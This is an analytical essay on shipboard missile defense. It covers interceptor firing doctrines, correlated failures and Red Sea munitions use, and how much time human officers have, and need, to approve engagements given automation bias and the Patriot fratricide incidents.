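According to Campbell, the US Navy commonly uses shoot-look-shoot and a mixed method, shoot-shoot-look-shoot, in which the crew fires two interceptors, checks, and fires a third only if both missed. The ship's commanding officer chooses between them. At a kill probability of 0.7, the mixed method lets 2.7% of incoming missiles through and uses an average of 2.09 interceptors per missile. Campbell recommends the mixed method against supersonic and hypersonic missiles and shoot-look-shoot against subsonic ones. He bases this on both cost and survival, and warns that a fast missile may not leave time to check and fire again.

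### When misses share a cause

All of this arithmetic assumes that one interceptor's miss tells you nothing about the next one's chances. Interceptors of the same type, guided by the same radar, can easily fail for the same reason. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, separates the two kinds of failure:

chance of a kill = (chance of no shared failure) × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

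Here k is the chance that one interceptor hits when no failure is shared by all of them, and n is the number fired. The term in square brackets approaches 1 as n grows, so the chance of a kill cannot exceed the chance of no shared failure.

Suppose a shared fault, such as a bad track, defeats every interceptor 10% of the time, and each interceptor hits 78% of the time otherwise. A single interceptor then hits about 70% of the time overall. Two interceptors fired at the same target both miss 14% of the time, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. Five all miss about 10% of the time, compared with 0.24% with independent misses.

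Campbell's figures show the same ceiling. He assumes the Aegis combat system detects an incoming missile 90% of the time, and his tables for two to six interceptors level off at 90% survival. He also counts detection twice, once in each shot's kill probability and once for the whole engagement, which lowers the two-shot figures by a few points. His summary nevertheless gives survival rates of 95% and 96%, above the 90% ceiling in his tables. He calls the kill probabilities notional, so the levelling-off is more informative than the exact percentages.

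Shared causes of failure have appeared in practice. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's badly built Al Hussayn missiles broke up and swerved as they fell. Wilkening puts the Patriot's kill probability against them at 0.09 to 0.25, possibly lower, far below the engineers' estimates. In US homeland defense, one failed test exposed a battery problem that earlier tests had not revealed and that was apparently common to two generations of interceptor, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*.

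Checking the result of one shot before firing the next helps more when interceptors may fail for the same reason. In the example with a 10% chance of a shared fault, a miss raises the chance that the fault is present to one in three, and a second identical interceptor has only a 52% chance of hitting. A crew that sees the miss before firing again can switch to a decoy or a different weapon, while a crew that fires a salvo has already exposed all of those interceptors to the same fault.

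### Counting the shots

The number of sequential shots follows from the reference values in four steps:

1. Work out how far away the missile is when the interceptor leaves. For the first shot this is D − v(M + h), where h is the time a person spends deciding.
2. Multiply that distance by u/(u + v) to get the meeting point.
3. If the meeting point is closer than the keep-out range, the shot doesn't count and the sequence ends.
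4. Otherwise, subtract the distance the missile flies during the look. The next interceptor leaves at that point, and the count returns to step 2.

With an assumed look of 5 s and an instant human decision, the two sea-skimming cases come out as follows.

| Shot | Case A: missile distance at launch | Case A: meeting point | Case B: missile distance at launch | Case B: meeting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
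| 1 | 25.3 km | 18.8 km | 19.4 km | 8.8 km |
| 2 | 17.4 km | 13.0 km | 3.7 km | 1.7 km (too close) |
| 3 | 11.5 km | 8.6 km | – | – |
| 4 | 7.1 km | 5.3 km | – | – |
| 5 | 3.9 km | 2.9 km | – | – |
| 6 | 1.4 km | 1.1 km (too close) | – | – |

The ship gets five shots at the subsonic missile and one at the Mach 3 missile. The later shots in Case A come quickly because each interceptor has a shorter distance to fly than the one before. The first takes 22 s to reach the missile and the fifth takes about 3 s.

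Case B falls just short of allowing a second shot, which would meet the missile 300 m inside the keep-out range. Shortening the look from 5 s to 4.3 s would make the second shot possible, and so would cutting the machine time from 8 s to 6.5 s. With the reference values, a sea-skimmer has to fly at about Mach 2.9 or faster to prevent a second shot.

The same method gives three shots in Case D, where the glider is first detected at 500 km, with meeting points at about 126, 30 and 5 km. Case C, the ballistic missile launched from 300 km away, also allows three shots if the radar detects it soon after launch, but its curved path requires solving for each meeting point separately. These counts are upper limits because they assume a constant interceptor speed and ignore the interval between launches.

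### What the first decision costs

The table gives the longest decision before the first launch that still leaves a given number of shots.

| Case | 5 shots | 4 shots | 3 shots | 2 shots | 1 shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: subsonic sea-skimmer | 13 s | 37 s | 55 s | 68 s | 78 s |
| B: Mach 3 sea-skimmer | – | – | – | – | 15 s |
| C: ballistic missile, detected early | – | – | 147 s | 210 s | 232 s |
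| D: glider, detected at 500 km | – | – | 62 s | 169 s | 197 s |

The last column shows the time left for a human decision. In Case A, an officer who takes 30 s to decide loses one of five shots, while in Case D an officer can take a full minute without losing any. In Case B, the ship has only one shot. Taking 10 s to decide moves the intercept point from 8.8 km to 4.2 km, and taking more than 15 s leaves no useful shot.

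If the officer takes 10 s to decide, the ship can fire only one shot at a sea-skimming missile faster than about Mach 2.2, the low-altitude speed of the Moskit, and none at one faster than about Mach 3.7.

In Case C, waiting may do no harm for another reason. An interceptor launched at once would meet the missile at an altitude of 68 km, but Campbell gives the SM-2 a ceiling of 33 km. An interceptor with that ceiling cannot launch towards a point it can reach until the missile is about 90 s from impact. If the radar detects the missile early, the officer has more than two minutes to decide before then.

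These figures assume that one approval covers the whole sequence. If the officer takes 5 s to approve each shot after the first, Case A allows four shots instead of five. If each approval takes 10 s, it allows three. Approving the sequence once keeps all five shots but gives the officer less say over each one.

### Defenses that have already lost the look

Some defenses don't have time to check whether the first shot hit before firing again. Wilkening assumed that land-based defenses close to their targets, such as Patriot, had time only for barrage fire (a salvo). Even when there is time to check, the second interceptor has less time to reach its target, so relying on a second shot shrinks the area a battery can protect.

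Wilkening applied this to a defense of the whole United States. He found that one site could not cover the continental United States with shoot-look-shoot, which would typically need four to nine sites, each with its own interceptors. The extra interceptors stocked at those sites would cancel out the number saved per incoming missile. He concluded that the method was probably not worthwhile there, especially since somebody would also have to confirm each kill before firing again.

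The system the United States built has a relatively long window because it engages warheads during their midcourse flight. But the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025) reports that nobody has tested the system in shoot-look-shoot mode. The study group also doubted that its sensors could tell a warhead from a good decoy or reliably confirm that an interceptor had destroyed one. The satellite sensors meant to help with this detect flashes, but they were not designed to show whether the object hit was a warhead.

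The Society therefore expects the defenders to fire four or five interceptors at each object they can't rule out as a warhead, so 44 interceptors are enough for eight to eleven objects. The study group considered an attack by ten missiles. If each released one convincing decoy, the defenders would need 80 to 100 interceptors.

The test record helps explain the large salvos. The interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. If each interceptor had a 55% chance of success and misses were independent, four fired at one warhead would stop it 96% of the time. Shoot-look-shoot, with up to four shots fired one at a time, would reach the same 96% with an average of about 1.7 interceptors per object, so the stock would last for about 25 objects. These estimates don't hold if the misses share a cause, and the tests were scripted and mostly easier than a real attack.

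A test in March 2019 came closest to trying several shots. According to the *GMD test table*, a list of the system's intercept tests, two interceptors launched less than a minute apart, and the second hit an object other than the warhead. This was a salvo, because the second interceptor launched before the first could have reached its target.

In Case B, the Mach 3 sea-skimmer arrives too quickly for the defender to check whether a shot has hit before firing again. The American homeland system allows minutes for that check, but it may not be able to confirm a kill. Better kill confirmation would not help in Case B unless it was also faster.

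### Paying for time with interceptors

A crew that takes longer to decide can keep the same chance of success by firing more interceptors together. To stop the missile in Case A at least 99% of the time, a crew needs up to four interceptors, however it spaces them, if each has a kill probability of 0.7 and misses are independent. Which plan uses the fewest interceptors on average depends on how many chances to fire are left.

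| Decision time in Case A | Chances used | Interceptors at each chance | Average used per missile | Missiles a stock of 48 covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 37 s | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.42 | about 34 |
| 37 to 55 s | 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.48 | about 32 |
| 55 to 68 s | 2 | 1, 3 | 1.90 | about 25 |
| 68 to 78 s | 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 12 |

Most of the officer's decision time adds little to interceptor use. An officer who takes 55 s instead of 37 s uses an average of 0.06 more interceptors per missile. Waiting through the last ten seconds uses more than two additional interceptors per missile and halves the number of missiles the stock can handle. Waiting also means that interceptors meet the missile closer to the ship, so in the plan with one chance, all four do so at close range.

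In Case B the ship has one chance to engage each missile, whatever the officer does, so it always uses 4 interceptors. Cutting its machine time to 6 s would allow a second chance and could lower the average to 1.9 interceptors, but only if the officer approved the first launch within about half a second. In practice, the ship would then use about two more interceptors per Mach 3 missile if it needed a person's approval than if it did not.

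A crew can usefully add only a limited number of interceptors. Wilkening treats four per target as a reasonable maximum because the defense cannot handle many interceptors in the air at once. Extra interceptors also don't help against a failure that affects all of them, such as a bad track, so waiting for a better track may be a better use of the crew's time than firing four interceptors at a bad one.

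### What the Navy fired in the Red Sea

The fighting against Yemen's Houthis since October 2023 is the best public evidence of how fast a navy uses up its munitions. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the US Navy's surface forces, said that ships had fired 220 missiles and 160 five-inch gun shells. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports that they did so "over the course of 380 separate engagements". But 220 and 160 add up to 380, so that may be the number of rounds fired, not the number of engagements. If so, these figures can't be used to estimate how many interceptors crews fired at each target.

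In the same remarks, McLane gave a more useful figure, saying the Navy was "at about two rounds per incoming missile", according to The War Zone's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. Crews would average two rounds if they always fired pairs, but also if they used patient shoot-look-shoot with a kill probability of about 0.5, so the average doesn't show which method the ships used. With a kill probability of 0.7, shoot-look-shoot would average at most 1.43 rounds.

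The naval analyst Holmes said in Military Times' *What the Navy is learning from its fight in the Red Sea* (2024) that he did not know the doctrine in use there, but that "you generally train to use multiple missiles per engagement". His remark and McLane's average make paired shots the more likely explanation, at least against missiles.

The 220 interceptors included 120 SM-2s and 80 longer-range SM-6s, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* (2025). Bryan Clark, a retired Navy commander at the Hudson Institute, said this was more than the Navy had used for air defense since the 1991 Gulf War. At Campbell's allowance of 48 per ship, five destroyers would have more than 220. A caption in *Fleet at Risk as Navy Struggles to Refill Missile Stores* (2025) refers to "thousands" of interceptors, which seems inconsistent with the Navy's count.

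Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the Navy's director of surface warfare, said in CSIS's *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024) that the Navy could not yet reload its vertical launch cells at sea, so a destroyer that empties them has to leave the area. The number of interceptors left on board therefore limits the crew more than their price does. An SM-2 costs about $2 million, so firing two or three extra is cheap compared with losing a $2.5 billion ship.

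Pyle also said that a ship wants to engage at the longest possible range "to give yourself decision space". But the officer has to approve such an early shot sooner. Ships can then fall back on shorter-range interceptors and finally on a rapid-fire gun, which give them more chances than the reference ship has with its single type of interceptor.

By mid-2024 the Navy was using cheaper Sidewinder and Hellfire missiles against drones, Task & Purpose reports. Pyle also wanted crews to get comfortable with jamming and decoys, which save interceptors. Tom Karako, who interviewed him, pointed out that many of the cheaper weapons work only at short range, so the crew has to let the threat come closer and accept more risk. Pyle answered that the Navy would not field a weapon that raised the risk to the crew unacceptably, and that the fleet would have a say in how to use it.

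## How long a person needs to make an engagement decision

The shot counts so far gave an officer 5, 10 or 30 s to decide, without asking what a person can do in that time. Writers on missile defense use the word "decision" for at least four acts, and the slowest can take a hundred times as long as the fastest:

- Pressing a key on cue: the operator waits for a signal and responds to it.
- Vetoing: the system fires unless the operator stops it.
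- Confirming: the system waits until the operator agrees, and the operator first checks a cue or two, such as the track's speed and height.
- Judging afresh: an officer works out from the evidence whether the track is hostile and whether the law and the rules of engagement allow an attack on it.

According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system fires in automatic mode unless an operator halts it, and in semi-automatic mode only after an operator authorizes it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years. In either mode, an operator can let a launch go ahead without independently judging whether to fire. If a record shows only that an operator approved a launch after 4 s, readers can't tell whether the operator examined the radar track first.

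### Pressing a key on cue

In the experiments that Hick described in *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952), people watched a set of lamps and pressed the key that matched whichever one lit up. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, n:

T ≈ 0.15 s × log₂(n + 1)

Hick's formula gives a reaction time of about 0.24 s for two options and 0.52 s for ten. Hick tested only a few practised people, but later researchers found the same pattern in many larger experiments. Giving an operator ten buttons instead of two should add about 0.3 s, if each signal has one correct response that the operator has already learned.

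*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a test closer to an operator's work, in which 32 people made easy and difficult choices with and without an automated aid. More than 99% of responses came 0.1 to 1.5 s after the prompt. People responded faster with no aid than with an unreliable one, so a recommendation can slow a decision as well as speed it up.

The researchers excluded four other participants who got fewer than half of the difficult trials right when a usually reliable aid was wrong, taking this as a sign that they weren't engaging with the task. But an operator who simply trusts the system would get the same scores, so the remaining results may understate how often people follow a wrong aid.

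### Stopping a system that is about to fire

A veto takes longer than a key press because the operator first has to notice that something is wrong. Nobody appears to have published veto times for missile crews. The closest measurements come from self-driving cars that ask the driver to take over.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume manual control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies, many with urgent requests, and found an average takeover time of just under 3 s.

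A veto would probably take a missile crew at least 3 s. The drivers usually got an alarm telling them to act, but when a defense system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the display shows an ordinary hostile track and no alarm flags the mistake. Putting hands on a steering wheel also takes less time than working out what is going on. Hawley writes that operators who have handed a task over to automation are slower to detect an abnormal situation and then take longer to regain control.

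Experiments also tend to make agreement and refusal equally easy. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants pressed one key to agree with advice about a possible bone fracture and another to disagree. Under a veto rule, an operator agrees to a launch by doing nothing, so an operator who approved looks the same afterwards as one who was distracted.

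### Confirming after a check

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports how quickly people weigh a recommendation under little time pressure. In each of 160 rounds, 377 American adults made an estimate, saw an AI system's recommendation and then gave a final estimate. The median first estimate came 4 s into the round and the median final estimate came at 7 s. Participants had 60 s per round but reached that limit in only 68 of about 60,000 rounds. The stakes were low, with average pay of about $10, but the result is a warning that people given a minute to decide may use only a few seconds of it.

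In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 s and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After a first answer, each participant saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Seeing the verdicts improved overall accuracy at every viewing time, and most at 2 s, but wrong verdicts lowered accuracy at all three.

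Hua and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people without a time limit took 5 to 6 s to match two faces. In one of those studies, people were right about 60% of the time after seeing the faces for 0.2 s and nearly 90% of the time after 2 s. Time pressure doesn't always matter. When Hua and colleagues first ran their experiment with an easier set of faces, they found no significant effects.

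The participants who had the system's help were, on average, less accurate than the system alone. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let a be the system's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects and o the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overturns. Their combined accuracy is

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

A person who reviews a system's answers improves accuracy only if the share of errors they correct is more than a/(1 − a) times the share of correct answers they overturn, where a is the system's accuracy. For a system that is right 92.3% of the time, that multiple is 12. Someone who corrects half of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct answers lowers accuracy from 92.3% to 91.5%. With a 99% accurate system, a person who overturns 1% of correct answers would have to correct more than 99% of the errors to improve accuracy.

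This counts all errors as equally bad, but in missile defense some are worse than others. If shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad as refusing to fire at one real missile, the ratio the officer must beat falls from 12 to 1.2. So a confirmation step can be worth having even if it lowers the share of correct decisions, as long as the officer is better than chance at spotting wrong recommendations.

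Showing the advice after people have made their own judgment may help them tell good advice from bad. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching (2026)*, some participants saw the AI system's answer only if it contradicted their own. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the system was wrong, but only 41% of the time when they were wrong and the system was right. Their overall accuracy, however, did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice in the usual way. This method also takes longer than a quick check, because people must first make a complete judgment unaided.

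### Judging a track afresh

The US Navy studied engagement decisions in a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It began the program after the crew of USS *Stark* failed to fire at an aircraft that hit the ship with two missiles in 1987, and the crew of USS *Vincennes* fired missiles at an airliner in 1988 about seven minutes after first detecting it.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (1996), write that an officer with full data would use about twelve variables to determine a track's identity and intent, and that two or three alone do not give a definitive answer. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft fly in between. The trend often matters more than the current reading, but it takes time to appear. An airliner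 climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains only about 330 feet in 10 seconds.

*Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) examines how experienced commanding officers on Aegis cruisers, and the tactical action officers who run the ship's defense on their behalf, made decisions in real incidents. The officers mostly recognized the kind of situation they were in and took the action that went with it. According to Klein's *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997), they compared options less than 5% of the time.

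In a related analysis reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), 87% of the information officers exchanged while working out what was happening involved matching events to ones they had seen before, and another 12% involved building a story to explain evidence that didn't fit. When they chose what to do, 94% of their choices came from recognizing which tactic the rules of engagement called for.

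Klein first described this way of deciding in a study of fire commanders, which is also the source of the best-known decision time. His team examined 156 decision points in more than 30 fires, and the commanders made more than 80% of the decisions in less than a minute. They usually took the first workable action that came to mind, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they saw a problem. The times come from the commanders' memories, and "less than a minute" could mean 10 s or 50 s. The commanders could also see the fire, while a ship's officer sees symbols on a screen.

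Ambiguous cases take longer. Ryan Hilger, a US Navy engineering officer, argues on the blog Station HYPO that naval crews can take several minutes to recognize a situation and act, even when they have reason to expect combat. He bases this on the *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents, in which the crews had to interpret an aircraft's behavior. A missile already diving at a ship is easier to interpret.

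Klein found that experts rarely deliberate even when they have time, which complicates the case for giving officers more time to deliberate. But experts' ability to recognize what a situation calls for depends on their experience. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people can develop it only where events follow regular patterns and they get enough practice to learn them. Fire commanders see many fires and find out how each one went, but most missile crews never face a real attack, so they learn the patterns from exercises.

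Recognition can also lead an officer to stick with a wrong assessment. Morrison and colleagues report that some TADMUS teams kept their first assessment of a track for the whole scenario, regardless of new information. Others confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending.

The teams acted too late more often than too early. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes ten pilot sessions in which observers counted 148 errors. Of these, 37 were delays in noticing a contact, taking control of it or warning it, and only two were warnings issued too early. The most common single error, with 33 cases, was losing track of the overall picture.

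### Why a short interval may contain no judgment

The studies above timed people who did what researchers asked. But a person can spend the same few seconds without judging anything. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI system improved the experts' results overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing its estimate. The time limit didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the experts rely more on the system, and their mistakes were larger.

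Other findings are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied less. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their own work. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Trained crews may therefore be less prone to automation bias than laboratory volunteers.

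Little military evidence supports that hope. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that behavioral research on automation bias in military settings is limited. The study compares people from the US Military Academy with the general public on a hypothetical target identification task.

Loss of attention is another reason. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that staying alert while nothing happens is hard mental work, and that it is unrealistic to expect it of people who monitor automated systems for long periods. When something does happen, they spend much of that minute finding out what is going on.

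Operators may also depend on a display they don't have time to check. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley counts these as two of the 11 engagements that involved Patriot's ballistic missile defense. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense.

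Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently to give people a second look before the system fired. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order caused the first available launcher to fire, although nobody had decided to fire. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, but the interceptor's seeker found the F-18.

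An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the Army had encouraged them to trust the system. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force required that it specifically authorize every Patriot shot, but according to Hawley a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that.

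Asking the system for its reasons doesn't always help crews make a better decision. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people relied more on an AI system when a large language model explained its predictions, but much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

### Proposals for a minimum condition

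Campaigners and lawyers have tried to define the least a person must do for a weapon to count as under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a paper for the group, Roff and Moyes call for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability afterwards.

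The roboticist Noel Sharkey set a more demanding standard in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). He wants the commander to understand the situation around the target, take an active part in the decision, and have enough time to consider what the target is and what harm the attack could do. Sharkey rejects systems that give a person only a short time to veto an attack, because he thinks they encourage automation bias and leave no opportunity to doubt the system's choice.

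In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and requiring effective human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

None of these texts gives a minimum number of seconds for an engagement decision. The US requirement for "positive human control" doesn't set one either, since Hawley says nobody has clearly defined it. He complains that officials can claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

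In Chuter's *Navies must focus on auto EW systems to survive hypersonic missiles* (2017), Paul Bradbeer, a sales manager at the electronic warfare company MASS, says that responses with a person in the loop won't be able to cope with hypersonic weapons. The article gives no figure for how long those responses take.

The time a person needs to make an engagement decision depends on how ambiguous the track is. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defense, examines the Patriot shootdowns and three airliners that air defenses destroyed in 1988, 2014 and 2020. All of the aircraft had people aboard, and the crucial question in each case was what the track really was. A fixed minimum number of seconds for the decision would be easy to check and would show which systems can't leave a person any time. But a 30 s minimum would prevent a ship from defending itself against a Mach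 3 sea-skimming missile, which is easy to identify, and may be too short for an unidentified aircraft near a civil air route.

A minimum time also doesn't ensure that the operator considers the decision. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, participants had to keep each case on the screen for at least 20 s. An operator under the same rule could spend that time looking elsewhere, and 20 s is longer than the roughly 15 s the officer has in Case B, the Mach 3 sea-skimmer. A set minimum could even weaken control if commanders came to treat any approval given after it as sufficient.

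The Red Cross's limits on targets and areas avoid this problem because commanders can apply them before an attack. They also suit missile defense better than Sharkey's standard does, since he was writing mainly about attacks in which civilians could be near the target.

### Whether preparation can replace time

The most persuasive reply is that crews do much of their thinking before the missile appears. Hutchins and Kowalski write that a ship's team normally spends several weeks in transit to its station and uses that time to review the local threats, the rules of engagement and possible scenarios. After their pilot sessions, they concluded that participants should get similar material a week before the experiment, to better match what happens aboard ship. If officers mostly recognize a situation and apply a tactic they already know, this preparation covers much of the decision, including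 most of the legal part.

Better displays can support the same process. Morrison and colleagues tested a prototype that showed each track's history beside the preplanned responses to it. Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the prototype and two without it. With it, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and were more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The trial was small and did not measure how long each judgment took.

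Hawley accepts that training is essential but doubts that the usual kind is enough. Before 2003, he says, Patriot training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews who did well in them could still fail when something unfamiliar happened. The Army later added incidents like those in Iraq to the training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Operators also moved on to other jobs before they became proficient.

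Hawley thinks a large ballistic missile attack would overwhelm operators who tried to approve every shot, and that distrusting the automation can be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

A crew can decide in advance how to respond to a given type of threat, but not whether a particular track belongs to that type. A person therefore has to at least confirm the classification during the engagement, or accept beforehand that the system may get it wrong. A well-prepared crew needs less time for that check, but no published study shows how much less.

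| Act | Likely time | Main evidence | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a key on cue | 0.2 to 1.5 s | Hick; *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* | Firm for an alert person who knows the response |
| Veto a recommendation | About 3 s after an alarm, sometimes more than 20 s; possibly never without one | Eriksson and Stanton; Zhang and colleagues; Hawley | Firm for drivers, weak for missile crews |
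| Confirm after checking a cue or two | 4 to 10 s | *Learning from an Unknown DGP*; Hua and colleagues | Fair for simple laboratory tasks, untested for missile crews |
| Judge a familiar situation afresh | Under 1 min | Klein | Fair for fire commanders, based on their own accounts |
| Judge an ambiguous track afresh | Several minutes | Station HYPO | Weak, based on two naval incidents |

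## How much time is left for a person, and where the decision can be placed

For a last shot at one missile, the officer on the reference ship has about 78 s to decide in Case A, the subsonic sea-skimmer, and about 15 s in Case B, the Mach 3 one. Case C, the ballistic missile, leaves about two minutes. Case D, the glider, leaves nearly three minutes if the radar detects it at 500 km, but no time if a small radar signature delays detection to 94 km.

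| Line of the budget | A | B | C | D, seen at 500 km | D, seen at 94 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detection | 27.6 km | 27.6 km | 60 s after launch | 500 km | 94 km |
| Keep-out range | 2 km | 2 km | 30 km | 20 km | 20 km |
| Time for the missile to reach it | 88 s | 25 s | 169 s | 200 s | 31 s |
| Minus fly-out time | 2 s | 2 s | 35 s | 24 s | 24 s |
| Engagement window | 86 s | 23 s | 134 s | 176 s | 7 s |
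| Minus machine time | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Human remainder | 78 s | 15 s | 126 s | 168 s | −1 s |

Cases C and D assume keep-out ranges of 30 km and 20 km instead of the standard 2 km, because the wreckage of a ballistic missile or glider intercepted at 2 km would reach the ship in about a second. If the captain accepted an intercept at 2 km, the officer would have about 50 s more to decide in Case C and 29 s more in Case D.

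In Case C, the missile flies for 247 s and is 18 s from impact when it comes within 30 km. An interceptor with the SM-2's ceiling cannot usefully launch until 90 s before impact, so the officer can think for 89 s of the two minutes without delaying the first shot.

A glider that loses speed to drag would leave the officer about 43 s more than the Case D figure, while one that is hard to detect by radar would leave less. With the National Research Council committee's radar, a glider with a radar cross-section of one square metre would leave 84 s, and one with a tenth of a square metre would leave 30 s. That radar would detect a glider with a hundredth of a square metre at 94 km. A stronger radar, able to detect one square metre at 500 km, would detect the same glider at 158 km and leave 26 s.

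### Which input moves each result most

The next table makes each input 20% worse for the defender, one at a time, and gives the seconds the officer loses.

| Input made 20% worse | A (78 s) | B (15 s) | C (126 s) | D, seen at 500 km (168 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection distance (warning time in C) | 19 s | 5 s | 37 s | 42 s |
| Missile speed | 15 s | 4 s | – | 33 s |
| Keep-out range | 2 s | 1 s | 11 s | 6 s |
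| Interceptor speed | 1 s | 1 s | 9 s | 6 s |
| Machine time | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |

The speed entry for Case C is blank because a ballistic missile's speed mostly follows from its range.

Detection matters most in every case, and Case B loses the largest share of its time, more than a third. No time is left for a decision if the radar first detects the Mach 3 missile about 12.6 km away, the subsonic one 5 km away or the glider 96 km away. In Case C, none is left if detection comes 61 s before impact. Since sea clutter or a headland can easily hide a low missile until it is 10 km away, 15 s is close to the most time a person could have in Case B.

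Varying every input by 20% understates the effect of machine time, because nobody outside a navy knows machine time to within 20%. If it were actually 16 s, Case A would still leave a person 70 s, but Case B would leave only 7 s.

Decoys could overturn the result for Case C. An officer who waits for re-entry to reveal the decoys can identify them about half a minute before impact, but an interceptor must launch at least 53 s before impact to intercept at 30 km. The ship must therefore either accept a much closer intercept or fire at every object.

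### Several missiles at once

When several missiles arrive together, an officer who decides on each one in turn has to divide the remainder among them.

| Case | 1 missile | 2 missiles | 4 missiles | 8 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 s | 39 s | 19 s | 10 s |
| B | 15 s | 7 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| C | 126 s | 63 s | 31 s | 16 s |
| D, seen at 500 km | 168 s | 84 s | 42 s | 21 s |

The officer regains some of this time if the attacker mistimes the salvo. If n missiles arrive s seconds apart and the officer would have H seconds to decide on one missile alone, the officer has up to (H + (n − 1)s)/n seconds for each, as long as this is more than s. Four subsonic missiles arriving 10 s apart leave 27 s each, compared with 19 s if they arrive together. The officer may have less time if the ship is short of radar beams or its launcher needs time between shots.

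### Which kind of decision fits

According to the earlier evidence, a quick confirmation takes 4 to 10 s, a fresh judgment of a familiar situation takes under a minute, and a fresh judgment of an ambiguous track takes several minutes.

| Case | What fits one missile | What fits four at once |
|---|---|---|
| A | Judging a familiar track afresh | Confirming each one |
| B | Confirming after a quick check, with little to spare | A key press for each, or one confirmation for all four |
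| C | Judging a familiar track afresh | Confirming each one, or one fresh judgment for all four |
| D, seen at 500 km | Judging a familiar track afresh | Confirming each one, or one fresh judgment for all four |
| D, seen at 94 km | Nothing | Nothing |

A veto takes about 3 s after a clear alarm, so there would be time for one in every case except the late-detected glider. Without an alarm, an operator may need longer than Case B allows. At 10 s per confirmation, one officer could handle seven subsonic missiles arriving together but only one Mach 3 missile.

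None of the cases leaves the several minutes it can take to identify an ambiguous track. Even the glider seen at 500 km leaves less than three minutes. An officer who can't tell what an object is will therefore have to act on incomplete evidence or hold fire and risk the ship.

### Where the decision can go

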